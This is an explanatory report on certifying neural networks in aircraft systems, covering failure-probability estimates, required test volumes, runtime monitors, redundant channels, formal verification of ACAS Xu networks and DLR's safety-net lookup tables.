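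The team encoded the hazards, design and requirements in a machine-readable language so that a program can later assemble the safety argument from the evidence. In this file, the input filter and the neural network have the same identifier, so a program could attach evidence about one to the other, and a reviewer would have to catch the mistake.

### A helicopter system with a lower rating

*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis from Turin, gives a much lower rating to a system with almost the same name. Dalla Corte worked with Leonardo Helicopters on a hypothetical runway alignment system for large helicopters. The system predicts how the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next ten seconds and displays a correction towards the runway centreline.

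| | GE system | Turin system |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | After touchdown | Descent and approach, from 3,000 down to 50 feet |
| Input | Camera images | Position, speed, height and direction over the last 12 seconds |
| Conditions | Includes night | Daylight and good visibility |
| Authority | Level 2 or 3B: steers the aircraft | Level 1A: advises the pilot |
| Severity of a wrong output | Catastrophic, DAL A | Major, DAL C |
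| Severity of a loss | Catastrophic, DAL A | Minor, DAL D |
| Accuracy requirement | None | A limit on the share of large errors |

The difference in severity comes from what each system does rather than from the quality of its AI. The Turin system advises a helicopter pilot who can see the runway, compares the advice with the flight management system and decides whether to follow it. Its advice ends at 50 feet, before a mistake becomes hardest to correct, and the GE system starts after that point.

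Unlike the GE table, Dalla Corte also includes failures of the monitor that checks the inputs, with a separate failure condition for each. The monitor can block good data, which amounts to a loss of the function, or let unsuitable data through, which amounts to misleading guidance.

The thesis replaces the average loss with an exceedance rate, the share of test samples in which the error exceeds a set tolerance. For a function whose wrong output has a major effect, Dalla Corte proposes a limit of 5%, minus a margin for worse performance on new data. In the most difficult conditions, the limit is 7.5%. A tentative limit for catastrophic effects is 1%. These limits are shares of test samples, so they can't be compared directly with a target of one in a billion per flight hour.

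The usefulness of such a limit depends on its tolerance. Dalla Corte derives a tolerance of 0.2 nautical miles, or about 370 metres, from a navigation standard for approaches. At 120 knots, the helicopter covers only 617 metres in the ten seconds that the network predicts, so the prediction could be wrong by more than half that distance and still count as acceptable. That tolerance is far too loose for lining up with a runway a few dozen metres wide.

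The separate limit for difficult conditions would nevertheless improve the GE assessment. Night images make up a quarter of the GE test set but account for about 62% of the total squared error. A single average would hide this. Under Dalla Corte's rules, the developers would have to test the night images against a separate limit. If the network failed, they would have to train it further or remove night landings from its ODD.

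## Can a failure probability be given for a neural network?

Engineers can estimate a failure probability for a neural network, but testing alone can only support values far higher than aviation allows for catastrophic failures. Tests also usually measure failures as a share of images or samples, whereas a safety assessment needs a probability per flight hour.

It may seem odd that a frozen network has a failure probability at all, since it always gives the same answer to the same image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the probability through the inputs:

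P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) × P(x)

P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in service. The term 1_f(x) is 1 if the network f gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The sum is the share of wrong answers over a very long period of use. Only the images the aircraft encounters are random, so the same network can have a higher failure probability at a foggy airport than at a sunny one.

A test set can be used to estimate this sum if its images occur in the same proportions as in service. But the estimate counts every wrong answer, including many that never endanger the aircraft. Developers therefore need to know how many tests they have really done, which errors can endanger the aircraft and how often it is exposed to them.

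### How much testing a target requires

If a network's true failure probability per test is p, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes all n, engineers seeking 95% confidence reject any value of p that would make that result less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

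For example, 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure probability of at most one in 1,000. In the table, each flight hour counts as one test, and the hypothetical trial fleet has 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Severity | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the trial fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
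| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

A test campaign is expensive but possible for a major failure condition, and infeasible for a catastrophic one. Simulation doesn't solve the problem. A simulator can produce billions of flight hours, but the resulting bound applies to failures in the simulator, and the developers still have to show that real flights produce the same failures.

The numbers also hold only if no failure occurs. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the major target would require about 470,000 hours. If the developers retrain the network to remove the fault, they have a new network, so strictly speaking the count of hours starts again.

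### From camera frames to flight hours

A hypothetical camera system guides an aircraft during the last minute of its approach. It processes ten frames per second, or 600 per approach. The average flight lasts two hours. In tests, the system's neural network puts the runway dangerously far from its true position in one frame out of 1,000.

One wrong frame lasts a tenth of a second, in which the aircraft hardly changes course. Suppose the approach becomes dangerous only after ten wrong frames in a row. The conversion then has three steps:

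1. Multiply the error rate by the number of frames: 0.001 × 600 = 0.6 wrong frames per approach.
2. Work out how many runs of at least ten wrong frames these produce per approach.
3. Divide by two, because each approach belongs to a two-hour flight.

The difficulty is in step 2. Errors in successive frames are not independent, because the frames show almost the same scene, and glare that causes an error in one frame will usually still be there in the next. If the errors were independent, the chance that ten particular frames are all wrong would be 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. A run could start at about 600 places, so the estimate would be 6 × 10⁻²⁸ dangerous runs per approach, which is not credible.

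| How the wrong frames occur | Dangerous runs per approach | Dangerous runs per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 6 × 10⁻²⁸ | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Always in runs of 10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Always in runs of 20 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Throughout one approach in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

The network has the same error rate in every row. Dangerous runs are most frequent when each run is just long enough to do harm, because longer runs concentrate the errors in fewer approaches. Every dangerous run contains at least ten wrong frames, so an average of 0.6 wrong frames can produce at most 0.06 dangerous runs on average, whether or not the errors are independent. Even the last row is 50 times worse than the target for a major failure condition.

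Developers can avoid guessing about the frames by treating each approach as one test and counting the approaches that contain a dangerous run. A thousand approaches contain 600,000 frames but provide at most 1,000 independent tests, and fewer if many took place at the same airport on the same hazy afternoon. The 26,396 test images in the GE study also amount to fewer independent tests than their number suggests, because the simulated camera took them one second apart on a single runway.

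The system operates for only one minute of a two-hour flight. A target of 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour allows 2 × 10⁻⁵ per flight, all of which can be allotted to that minute. The allowed failure rate per hour of use is therefore 120 times the target. The developers also need only 2,500 hours of video instead of 300,000, but it must still show clean approaches from 150,000 flights.

Averaging over the flight makes the hourly failure rate depend on flight length. The same system's rate on ten-hour flights would be a fifth of its rate on two-hour flights, although each landing would be just as risky. An assessor should therefore also look at the failure probability per approach.

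All these figures depend on the test approaches resembling real ones. Suppose a dangerous run occurs in one clear approach out of 10,000 and in one hazy approach out of 100. If 2% of the test approaches are hazy, the average rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴. An airline that meets haze on 20% of its approaches will have a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻³, seven times as high, with the same network. The developers can correct for this if they know both proportions. Such information belongs in the distribution column, which DLR's researchers left mostly empty in their tables for PYCASX.

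A condition missing from the tests is a bigger problem. If it occurs in a share w of real approaches, the network might fail on all of those approaches, so developers have to add w to the bound on the failure probability. To support a claim of one in a billion, they would need to rule out conditions so rare that perhaps no airline has recorded one.

### Working backwards from the safety target

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, starts from the safety target and calculates how good the network has to be. His example is an emergency braking system adapted from a 2024 study by Dmitriev and colleagues. The system uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and warns the crew if they are about to enter a closed area. It can also apply the brakes, but Pai considers only the warning.

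Pilots look for the signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure condition, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The earlier study used a fault tree to set the sign detector's limit at 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight. With an average of two signs per flight, the limit for each sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one miss in 5,000. Pai describes this as a limit per taxi operation, although his calculation covers a single encounter with one sign.

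At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, the network has about 1.2 seconds to detect the sign. Detection has to begin within 85 metres. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking, which leaves 19 metres for detection. The network processes 12 images in those 1.2 seconds, and a conventional program confirms the sign if the network has detected it in at least six.

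The system therefore misses a sign when the network fails on seven or more of the 12 images. If it misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of this is:

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, for which the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image in ten could therefore meet a limit of one missed sign in 5,000.

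He then asks how many test images would establish such a miss rate. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance δ that a measured rate differs from the true one by more than a tolerance ε:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai chooses δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. These values require 26,393 independent images. A measured miss rate of 10% would then mean, with high confidence, that the true rate is below 11.2%. He notes that the inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution. A normal approximation would need only about 6,800 images.

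The calculation can expose design mistakes. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a cruder formula, accepted a miss rate of 0.19, and required five detections out of 12 to confirm a sign. By Pai's formula, that combination misses a sign about four times in 10,000, twice the limit.

But the formula assumes that images are independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. A network that detects nine out of ten signs in every image of them, and the tenth in none, would have the same 10% miss rate but would miss 500 times as many signs as the limit allows. In the worst case, with misses always in groups of seven, the system would fail on 17% of signs.

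Pai answers that he assumes independence only to set the requirements. Developers verifying the finished component must use realistic image sequences and must not assume it. This is a fair defence, but it makes the per-image limit much less useful. A network can meet that limit and still miss far too many signs, so developers must also test the limit for whole signs. By the 3/n rule, that takes 15,000 different encounters without a miss. An airport fleet could collect that many for a minor function, but it could not collect enough for a catastrophic target.

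The other assumptions also make the task easier than it would be in service. Pai assumes that the camera works, that the images arrive in order and undamaged, and that nothing else at the airport looks like a "No Entry" sign. The miss rate is also assumed to be constant, but it would change if airports introduced a new type of sign. Pai leaves out false alarms and admits that this makes the requirements too optimistic. A crew that often gets false warnings will soon stop paying attention to the real ones.

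### What MLEAP found

Methods like Pai's need test data that represent real operations and some assurance that a network will do as well in service as in tests. EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to look for practical tools. The team came from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP* (2024) that they tried the tools on three tasks: transcribing controllers' radio instructions, finding damage in images of aircraft, and reproducing the tables of ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision-avoidance system.

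The team tested mathematical bounds on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error on new inputs. The bounds were precise enough to be useful for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures based on the size of the weights looked better for networks that generalised worse. Two methods for handling unbalanced training data did not clearly improve results on ACAS Xu.

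A valid bound may still be far too loose for rare failures. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a tenfold gain in precision requires 100 times as many samples. With Pai's value of δ, developers would need 38 billion independent samples to measure an error rate to within 10⁻⁵.

The results on data completeness were weaker. Galibert and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, but no tool they tested could isolate even a few of them, and experts had to interpret every result. The underlying problem is that nobody can measure what a dataset lacks without knowing the full range of real conditions and how often each one occurs.

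Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. A network may need many extra examples of a rare event to learn how to handle it, but adding them makes the dataset's proportions unrealistic. Developers who want a failure probability should therefore keep a separate test set with realistic proportions, or weight the result for each condition by its share of real flights.

For robustness, the team compared statistical tests, expert trials and formal methods, which prove mathematically that an output stays within limits. Most of the proofs were local. Engineers might prove that no brightness change of up to 1% in one image shifts the estimated runway position by more than a metre, but that proof wouldn't cover another image. The effort also grows quickly with the size of the network, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit for formal verification at a few thousand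 neurons. Statistical tests work on larger networks, but they only sample the possible inputs, so the 3/n rule applies to them too.

Developers can avoid estimating a failure probability when they can list all the inputs, as with the lookup tables proposed for PYCASX. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), these tables store every input that the network is known to get wrong, so a large enough table can make even a poor network safe. Camera images are too numerous to list. The GE network's images have only 128 pixels, but with 256 brightness levels per pixel, about 10³⁰⁸ different images are possible.

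### Does the number belong in the safety assessment?

In aviation, engineers assign failure probabilities to hardware but rely on development assurance for software. They disagree about which approach suits the errors of a trained neural network.

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE leans towards treating a neural network as software, and treats only the supporting hardware, such as sensors and processors, as subject to random failure. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer also stress in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, because the model responds consistently to similar inputs.

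A deterministic network can still have a failure probability under Pai's definition, which places the randomness in the inputs. A better argument against assigning one is that the same definition fits any software bug. A bug also affects some share of the inputs, and one could add up their probabilities in the same way. The industry declined to do this because nobody knows those probabilities well enough, and they are even harder to know for a network that reads camera images. A figure such as 3 × 10⁻²⁸ can come from one careless assumption about independence. If it appears in a fault tree beside measured hardware rates, a reviewer may trust it just as much and approve a design with too few safeguards.

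Those who want a number can reply that a known error rate differs from a known bug. Engineers normally correct a bug that matters for safety, but the developers of a sign detector install it knowing that it will miss up to a tenth of the images. A fault tree that leaves out these misses in effect assigns them a probability of zero. The committee's own approach also relies on thresholds and an accepted level of error, so somebody has to decide what level the aircraft can tolerate. A calculation like Pai's is a better basis for that decision than a round number such as 95% accuracy.

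In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks for performance metrics that give a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur, at least where the safety assessment has to be quantitative. Applicants would define the failures, measure the error rates, add a margin for worse performance on new data, and account for any later processing that removes errors. They would also look for parts of the operational design domain (ODD) where large errors cluster, and restrict or protect the system there.

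The objection to EASA's route is that its result is an average with an uncertain margin. EASA cautions that its error estimates are averages, and it describes linking probability in machine learning to safety analysis as challenging and in need of further study. It also points out that failure rates for ordinary components are often imprecise, and that existing guidance therefore requires cautious estimates. Cautious estimates work well for a target of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵, where tests can show whether they are roughly right. At 10⁻⁹ there is nothing to check the estimate against, and other parts of the system would have to provide most of the protection.

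Relying on development rigour has a similar gap. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the kinds of evidence that a learned component needs, but does not specify how much is enough for a given level of criticality. A developer could therefore follow every step carefully and still not know whether the network is good enough for its task.

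The two treatments are compatible, and Pai expects authorities to require both an assurance level and a quantitative target. Developers need rigour to guard against mislabelled images and coding mistakes, because a test set may contain the same errors or fail to reveal them. The failure probability is most useful for rejecting designs. In the camera example, one bad approach in 1,000 would be unacceptable for a major failure condition however careful the documentation, and the developers can discover this after a few thousand test approaches.

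The dispute has mattered little for the least critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is DAL D, the level for minor failure conditions, for which the FAA requires no probability calculation. Since EASA's 2024 guidance and the draft standard exclude DAL A and B, the dispute matters most at DAL C. An applicant at this level could collect the 300,000 failure-free hours, but would have a strong financial reason to argue that rigour is enough.

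## Which technical safeguards reduce the risk?

Tests can't show that a neural network meets a target of one failure in a billion flight hours, so the rest of the system has to keep the network's errors from doing harm. Designers can block unsuitable inputs, check outputs, compare several channels, or prove properties of the network before it is used in flight.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How it works | Where it fails |
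|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Use of the network on data it wasn't built for | Compares each input with the ODD or the training data | Errors on ordinary inputs |
| Runtime monitor with a fallback | A wrong output that reaches the controls or the crew | Checks the AI component and switches to a simpler function | Plausible errors, or a fallback that isn't available |
| Redundant channels | Harm from an error in one channel | Compares the outputs of several channels | Causes that affect all channels |
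| Formal verification | Violations of a stated property | Proves the property for every input in a range | Properties nobody stated, and large networks |

### Input filters

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested filters on a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. They trained the network on synthetic images from a public dataset, after removing the 36% that lay outside the permitted approach path, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The network got 20.2% of the test images wrong by a strict standard, which counted an answer as correct only if the network's box around the runway closely matched the true one.

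The researchers added three monitors:

- The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude, as measured by other sensors, are within the permitted approach path.
- The out-of-distribution monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). It rejects the image if any of these values would be extreme for a training image.
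- The model-scope monitor looks at numbers inside the network, just before the output. It rejects the result if they fall outside the ranges that occurred when the network was right. Unlike the other two, it can catch errors on images that look ordinary.

In the table, the first three columns of percentages are shares of all test images, and the last column follows from them.

| Monitors in use | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
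|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors stop almost half of the errors, but only by rejecting 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have stopped 8.2 percentage points of errors instead of 9.7, so the images that pass are only slightly more reliable than before. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

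The out-of-distribution monitor is more useful when the image is damaged, but only for some kinds of damage. With a medium level of defocus blur, the network got 42% of the images wrong, and the monitor rejected all of those. It also rejected every image the network got right, which is reasonable if the camera is out of focus. With a medium level of blur that imitates frosted glass, the network got 39% of the images wrong, but the monitor rejected only 16% of those errors. It rejected 22% of the correct results, so it did worse than chance. Developers need to test a monitor against each kind of damage separately, and they can only test the kinds they think of.

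Another safeguard checks whether a vision system's outputs are geometrically consistent. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation, where a receiver with more satellites than it needs can check whether all their signals fit one position. Here, a network finds several points on the runway, and a conventional calculation searches for an aircraft position that fits them all. A large mismatch suggests that at least one point is wrong. When the researchers shifted the points at the far end of the runway by 184 metres, the mismatch distinguished these cases from normal ones. But the check misses errors that move all the points consistently, as if the aircraft were somewhere else, because the points still fit one position.

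### Monitors that hand over to a simpler function

After a filter rejects an image, something else has to guide the aircraft. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, examined ways to arrange an AI component and conventional parts to make the whole system safe. The most complete arrangement is run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the AI component's inputs, outputs or both, and a switch selects a conventional function when the monitor finds a problem. The standards body ASTM International has published a standard practice for this approach, *ASTM F3269-21* (2021).

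Suppose a network calculates steering commands from a camera image during an approach. A conventional monitor predicts the path each command would produce and compares it with fixed limits. If the path leaves the limits, a switch gives control to an ordinary autopilot that climbs away. This works well when a command would obviously turn the aircraft too sharply, but less well when the network has misplaced the runway by 30 metres, because the resulting commands are smooth and the monitor has no more accurate runway position to check them against.

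Fenn and colleagues see compelling evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation, and cite a system that automatically keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground. That case is favourable because a conventional program can predict a collision with the ground from the aircraft's motion and a terrain map, whereas there is no comparable formula for determining whether a camera image contains a runway.

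Designers can give the monitor its own sensor and have it look for conditions in which the network performs badly, such as poor visibility. They need to know those conditions in advance, and well enough to support the monitor's assurance level. Many out-of-distribution monitors are themselves machine-learned, so they raise the same assurance problem as the network.

Designers also need to consider carefully what the monitor shares with the AI component. If one program crops the camera image for both, a fault in that program can give both a bad image. The designers must then either develop the program as rigorously as the monitor or have the monitor use the raw image.

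The fallback is usually less capable than the AI component, since otherwise there would be little reason to install the AI. The fallback may only need to bring the aircraft to a safe state, and climbing away from the runway is often enough. But the designers must know how often the aircraft will depend on the fallback, because one that seems adequate when used on one approach in 10,000 may be a poor choice when used on one in ten.

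Fenn and colleagues also examine two methods from the car industry that change the AI's output instead of replacing the whole function. One substitutes a cautious value for the network's output when its estimated uncertainty is high, which doesn't help when the network is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. The other enlarges the boxes a network draws around obstacles by enough to guarantee that each box contains the whole obstacle. If the network misses an obstacle, there is no box to enlarge, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

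The FAA also treats run-time assurance as an incomplete solution. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, assessed it together with contingency management, which plans what an aircraft does after something goes wrong. The report calls for new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and for more research into real-time monitoring. It concludes that both assurance and certification need significant advances before AI can safely become part of safety-critical systems.

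### Redundant channels

Suppose three channels each give a wrong result once in 1,000 uses, so p = 0.001, and the system follows the majority. If the channels fail independently, the probability that at least two are wrong is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶

Now suppose a tenth of each channel's failures come from causes that affect all three. The channels then fail together with probability 0.1p, or 10⁻⁴. Each also fails on its own with probability 0.9p, so the probability of a wrong majority is about:

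10⁻⁴ + 3 × (9 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 1.02 × 10⁻⁴

| Event | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One given channel is wrong | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| At least two are wrong | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.02 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All three are wrong | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ |

The shared failures make a wrong majority 34 times more likely, and three channels are only about ten times better than one. A fourth or fifth channel would hardly help, because the shared causes would affect it too. Shared failures are also harder to notice because the channels may all give the same wrong answer, as in the runway alignment example.

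Three copies of one frozen network always give the same answer to the same image, so they share every error, and the extra copies protect only against broken hardware. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends using models that differ in type, starting parameters or the subset of the training data they learn from.

Training several networks from different starting parameters is the cheapest option and probably the weakest. It changes some of their errors, but not those caused by shared training data. If the data contain no snowy runways, none of the networks learns to recognize one. If the labels misplace the runway's corners, every network learns the same mistake. Separate cameras help when dirt covers one lens, but not when fog hides the runway from all of them.

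Conventional software has a similar problem. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers who worked independently from one specification still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) examines the same problem in 48 programs written by AI agents. The researchers tested all 17,296 possible groups of three with a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Of these groups, 11,844 had no failures, so the other 5,452 averaged about 416. Voting therefore helped a great deal on average, but a designer who picked an unlucky group would gain little. Most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification. In machine learning, the training data and labels largely define what the system should do, as a specification does for conventional software, so gaps in them are likely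 to have the same effect.

Redundancy is most convincing when the channels use sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a camera and a radio beam. Where that isn't possible, developers can run all channels on the same test approaches and count how often several fail together. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes two metrics for the reliability of object detectors that combine several models. But rare shared failures, like other rare failures, are hard to measure. By the 3/n rule, developers need 30,000 independent uses without a shared failure to support a claim that such failures occur in at most one in 10,000 uses.

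### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

Researchers have applied formal verification most thoroughly to the neural networks that compress the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The 45 networks together take up less than 3 megabytes, compared with more than 2 gigabytes for the table they replace. Each network has about 13,300 parameters and a total of 300 units in six hidden layers.

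*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that checks such networks. Each unit replaces negative sums with zero, so it is either off or passes its sum on unchanged. Once each unit is set to on or off, the network is a set of linear equations that standard methods can solve. But 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off, far too many to try. The tool therefore looks for an input that breaks the desired property and fixes a unit's state only when it can't make progress otherwise. If no such input exists, the property holds.

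The researchers checked ten properties. One was that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, and it held for all 42 networks to which it applied. Another limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The tool proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on four. A third property was false for 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable. The tool rounds numbers as it calculates, so its results are not quite a strict mathematical guarantee.

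These properties concern single outputs from the network. They don't show that two aircraft will stay apart, which also depends on how the aircraft moves and what the network advises a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop of advisories and aircraft movement. They worked backwards from collisions to see whether any permitted starting position could lead to one. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight.

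Even so, the method usually found a collision course within a minute. The researchers counted a horizontal distance below 500 feet at the same altitude as a collision. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a version that rounds its inputs to a grid, and only under restrictions on speed. One proof covered an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, or roughly 590 to 710 knots. Another fixed the aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185.

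In encounters where the vertical separation was changing, a set of 1.5 million ordinary random simulations produced only 0.07 collisions on average, so most test campaigns of this size would have missed the collisions entirely. The original developers had used the same number of simulations to assess the system.

Other researchers have proved more for simpler systems. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer created open versions called HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the HCAS and VCAS that DLR later used for PYCASX. They verified both by calculating the positions the aircraft could reach. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer removed the time limit from such proofs. They start with manoeuvres already proved safe for any length of time, then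 prove that the network always chooses one of them. For a vertical collision-avoidance system, the proof succeeded in some scenarios. In the others, the method listed every region where the network gives unsafe advice, and designers can use that list to build a fallback.

All these proofs depend on assumptions about sensors, pilots and the other aircraft. They also apply to networks whose inputs are a few meaningful numbers, which let an engineer define "the intruder is directly ahead" as a range of angles. Camera networks are harder to verify because of their size and because nobody can write "the image contains a runway" as a formula over a million pixels.

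### Safety nets

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published in August 2026, DLR researchers replace the proof with a complete test. The original collision-avoidance table gives the right advisory at a finite number of grid points, so a computer can try them all. The construction has four steps:

1. Train neural networks to reproduce the table. Since no other inputs matter, the researchers use the same points for training and testing.
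2. Run the networks on every grid point and compare each answer with the table.
3. Store every point that a network gets wrong, with the correct advisory, in a small lookup table. This is the safety net.
4. In flight, round each situation to the nearest grid point. Use the stored advisory if the safety net contains that point, and the network's advisory otherwise.

The researchers tried networks with two to seven hidden layers of 25 to 200 units each. Three to five layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. In the smaller networks, training them to pick an advisory rather than estimate a score for each one typically reduced the number of stored points at least tenfold. The table shows the final systems.

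| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit on a current flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory. On a desktop processor, they computed each advisory in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and ACAS X issues one advisory per second.

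The DLR researchers compare these sizes with a table for ACAS X that needs at least 4 gigabytes, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS. But that table belongs to a much larger system, and at the scale of HCAS and VCAS the networks save no memory. An ordinary array with one byte for the correct advisory at each grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, and would give exactly the same advisories as the safety nets without any neural network. A more compact format could shrink the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the array to about 17 MiB.

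The networks might save some memory at full scale, where a plain array would be very large. The researchers estimate that a realistic version of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. If 40 such networks were wrong as often as the present ones, the safety net would contain 168 million points. Even in the compact format, at 13 bytes per point, it would take up 2.2 gigabytes, more than four times the memory of that flight management computer. The researchers caution that their results do not estimate the size of a certified system.

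The guarantee of correct advice holds only at the grid points. HCAS has a grid line every nine degrees of bearing, so rounding can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At 20,000 feet away, that moves the intruder almost 1,600 feet to the side, three times the distance that counts as a near collision. The original system calculates values between grid points instead of rounding. Damour and colleagues built an earlier hybrid in 2021 and proved that its network agreed with the table across whole regions, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time to conflict. HCAS also fixes the speed of both aircraft, at 200 feet per second (118 knots).

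"Correct" here means "the same as the table", so the safety net preserves any bad advice the table contains. The method is still attractive where it can be used, because a complete test shows exactly how the network behaves on the grid.

### When can the AI component have a lower DAL?

If a function is DAL A, its AI component normally needs to be DAL A too. Current guidance for learned components stops at DAL C, so a designer has to lower the component's required level to DAL C. Fenn and colleagues explain which arrangements could allow this under current practice.

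| Arrangement | What the conventional part does | Lowest DAL for the AI component |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | Nothing | A |
| Active monitor | Disconnects the output or marks it as invalid | C, if the monitor is DAL A |
| Backup | Takes over when the AI component reports its own failure | C, if the backup is DAL A and independent |
| Run-time assurance | Monitors, switches and provides a fallback | C, if all these parts are DAL A |
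| Input partitioning, as in safety nets | Handles the inputs that the network gets wrong | A |

Safety nets don't lower the design assurance level (DAL) because nothing checks the network on the inputs it handles. The DLR researchers respond that the complete test meets EASA's verification objectives directly. This is a strong argument for a finite grid, but it concerns the evidence for the network and doesn't change the DAL.

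A reduction from A to C comes with further conditions. Designers can claim it only once, so if they have already lowered the requirement because another system provides the same function, they can't lower it again for a monitor inside the AI system. No failure of the AI component may disable the monitor, and separate computers and power supplies can help prevent this. The monitor must also detect every failure condition of the AI component under all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for AI, and the runway monitors caught only half of the errors.

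Suppose a camera system becomes dangerously wrong on one approach in 1,000, an undetected error is catastrophic, and each flight lasts two hours. The target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour allows 2 × 10⁻⁹ per approach, so the monitor may miss only one dangerous approach in 500,000. By the 3/n rule, its developers would have to test it on 1.5 million dangerous approaches without a miss. Encountering that many at the natural rate would take 1.5 billion approaches, the same number needed to test the complete system directly.

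The monitor therefore helps provide the evidence only if developers don't have to wait for failures to occur naturally. They can create failures in a simulator, but must then show that real ones look similar. Or they can use a monitor simple enough for analysis to show which errors it will catch, such as a limit on the steering angle but not a second neural network.

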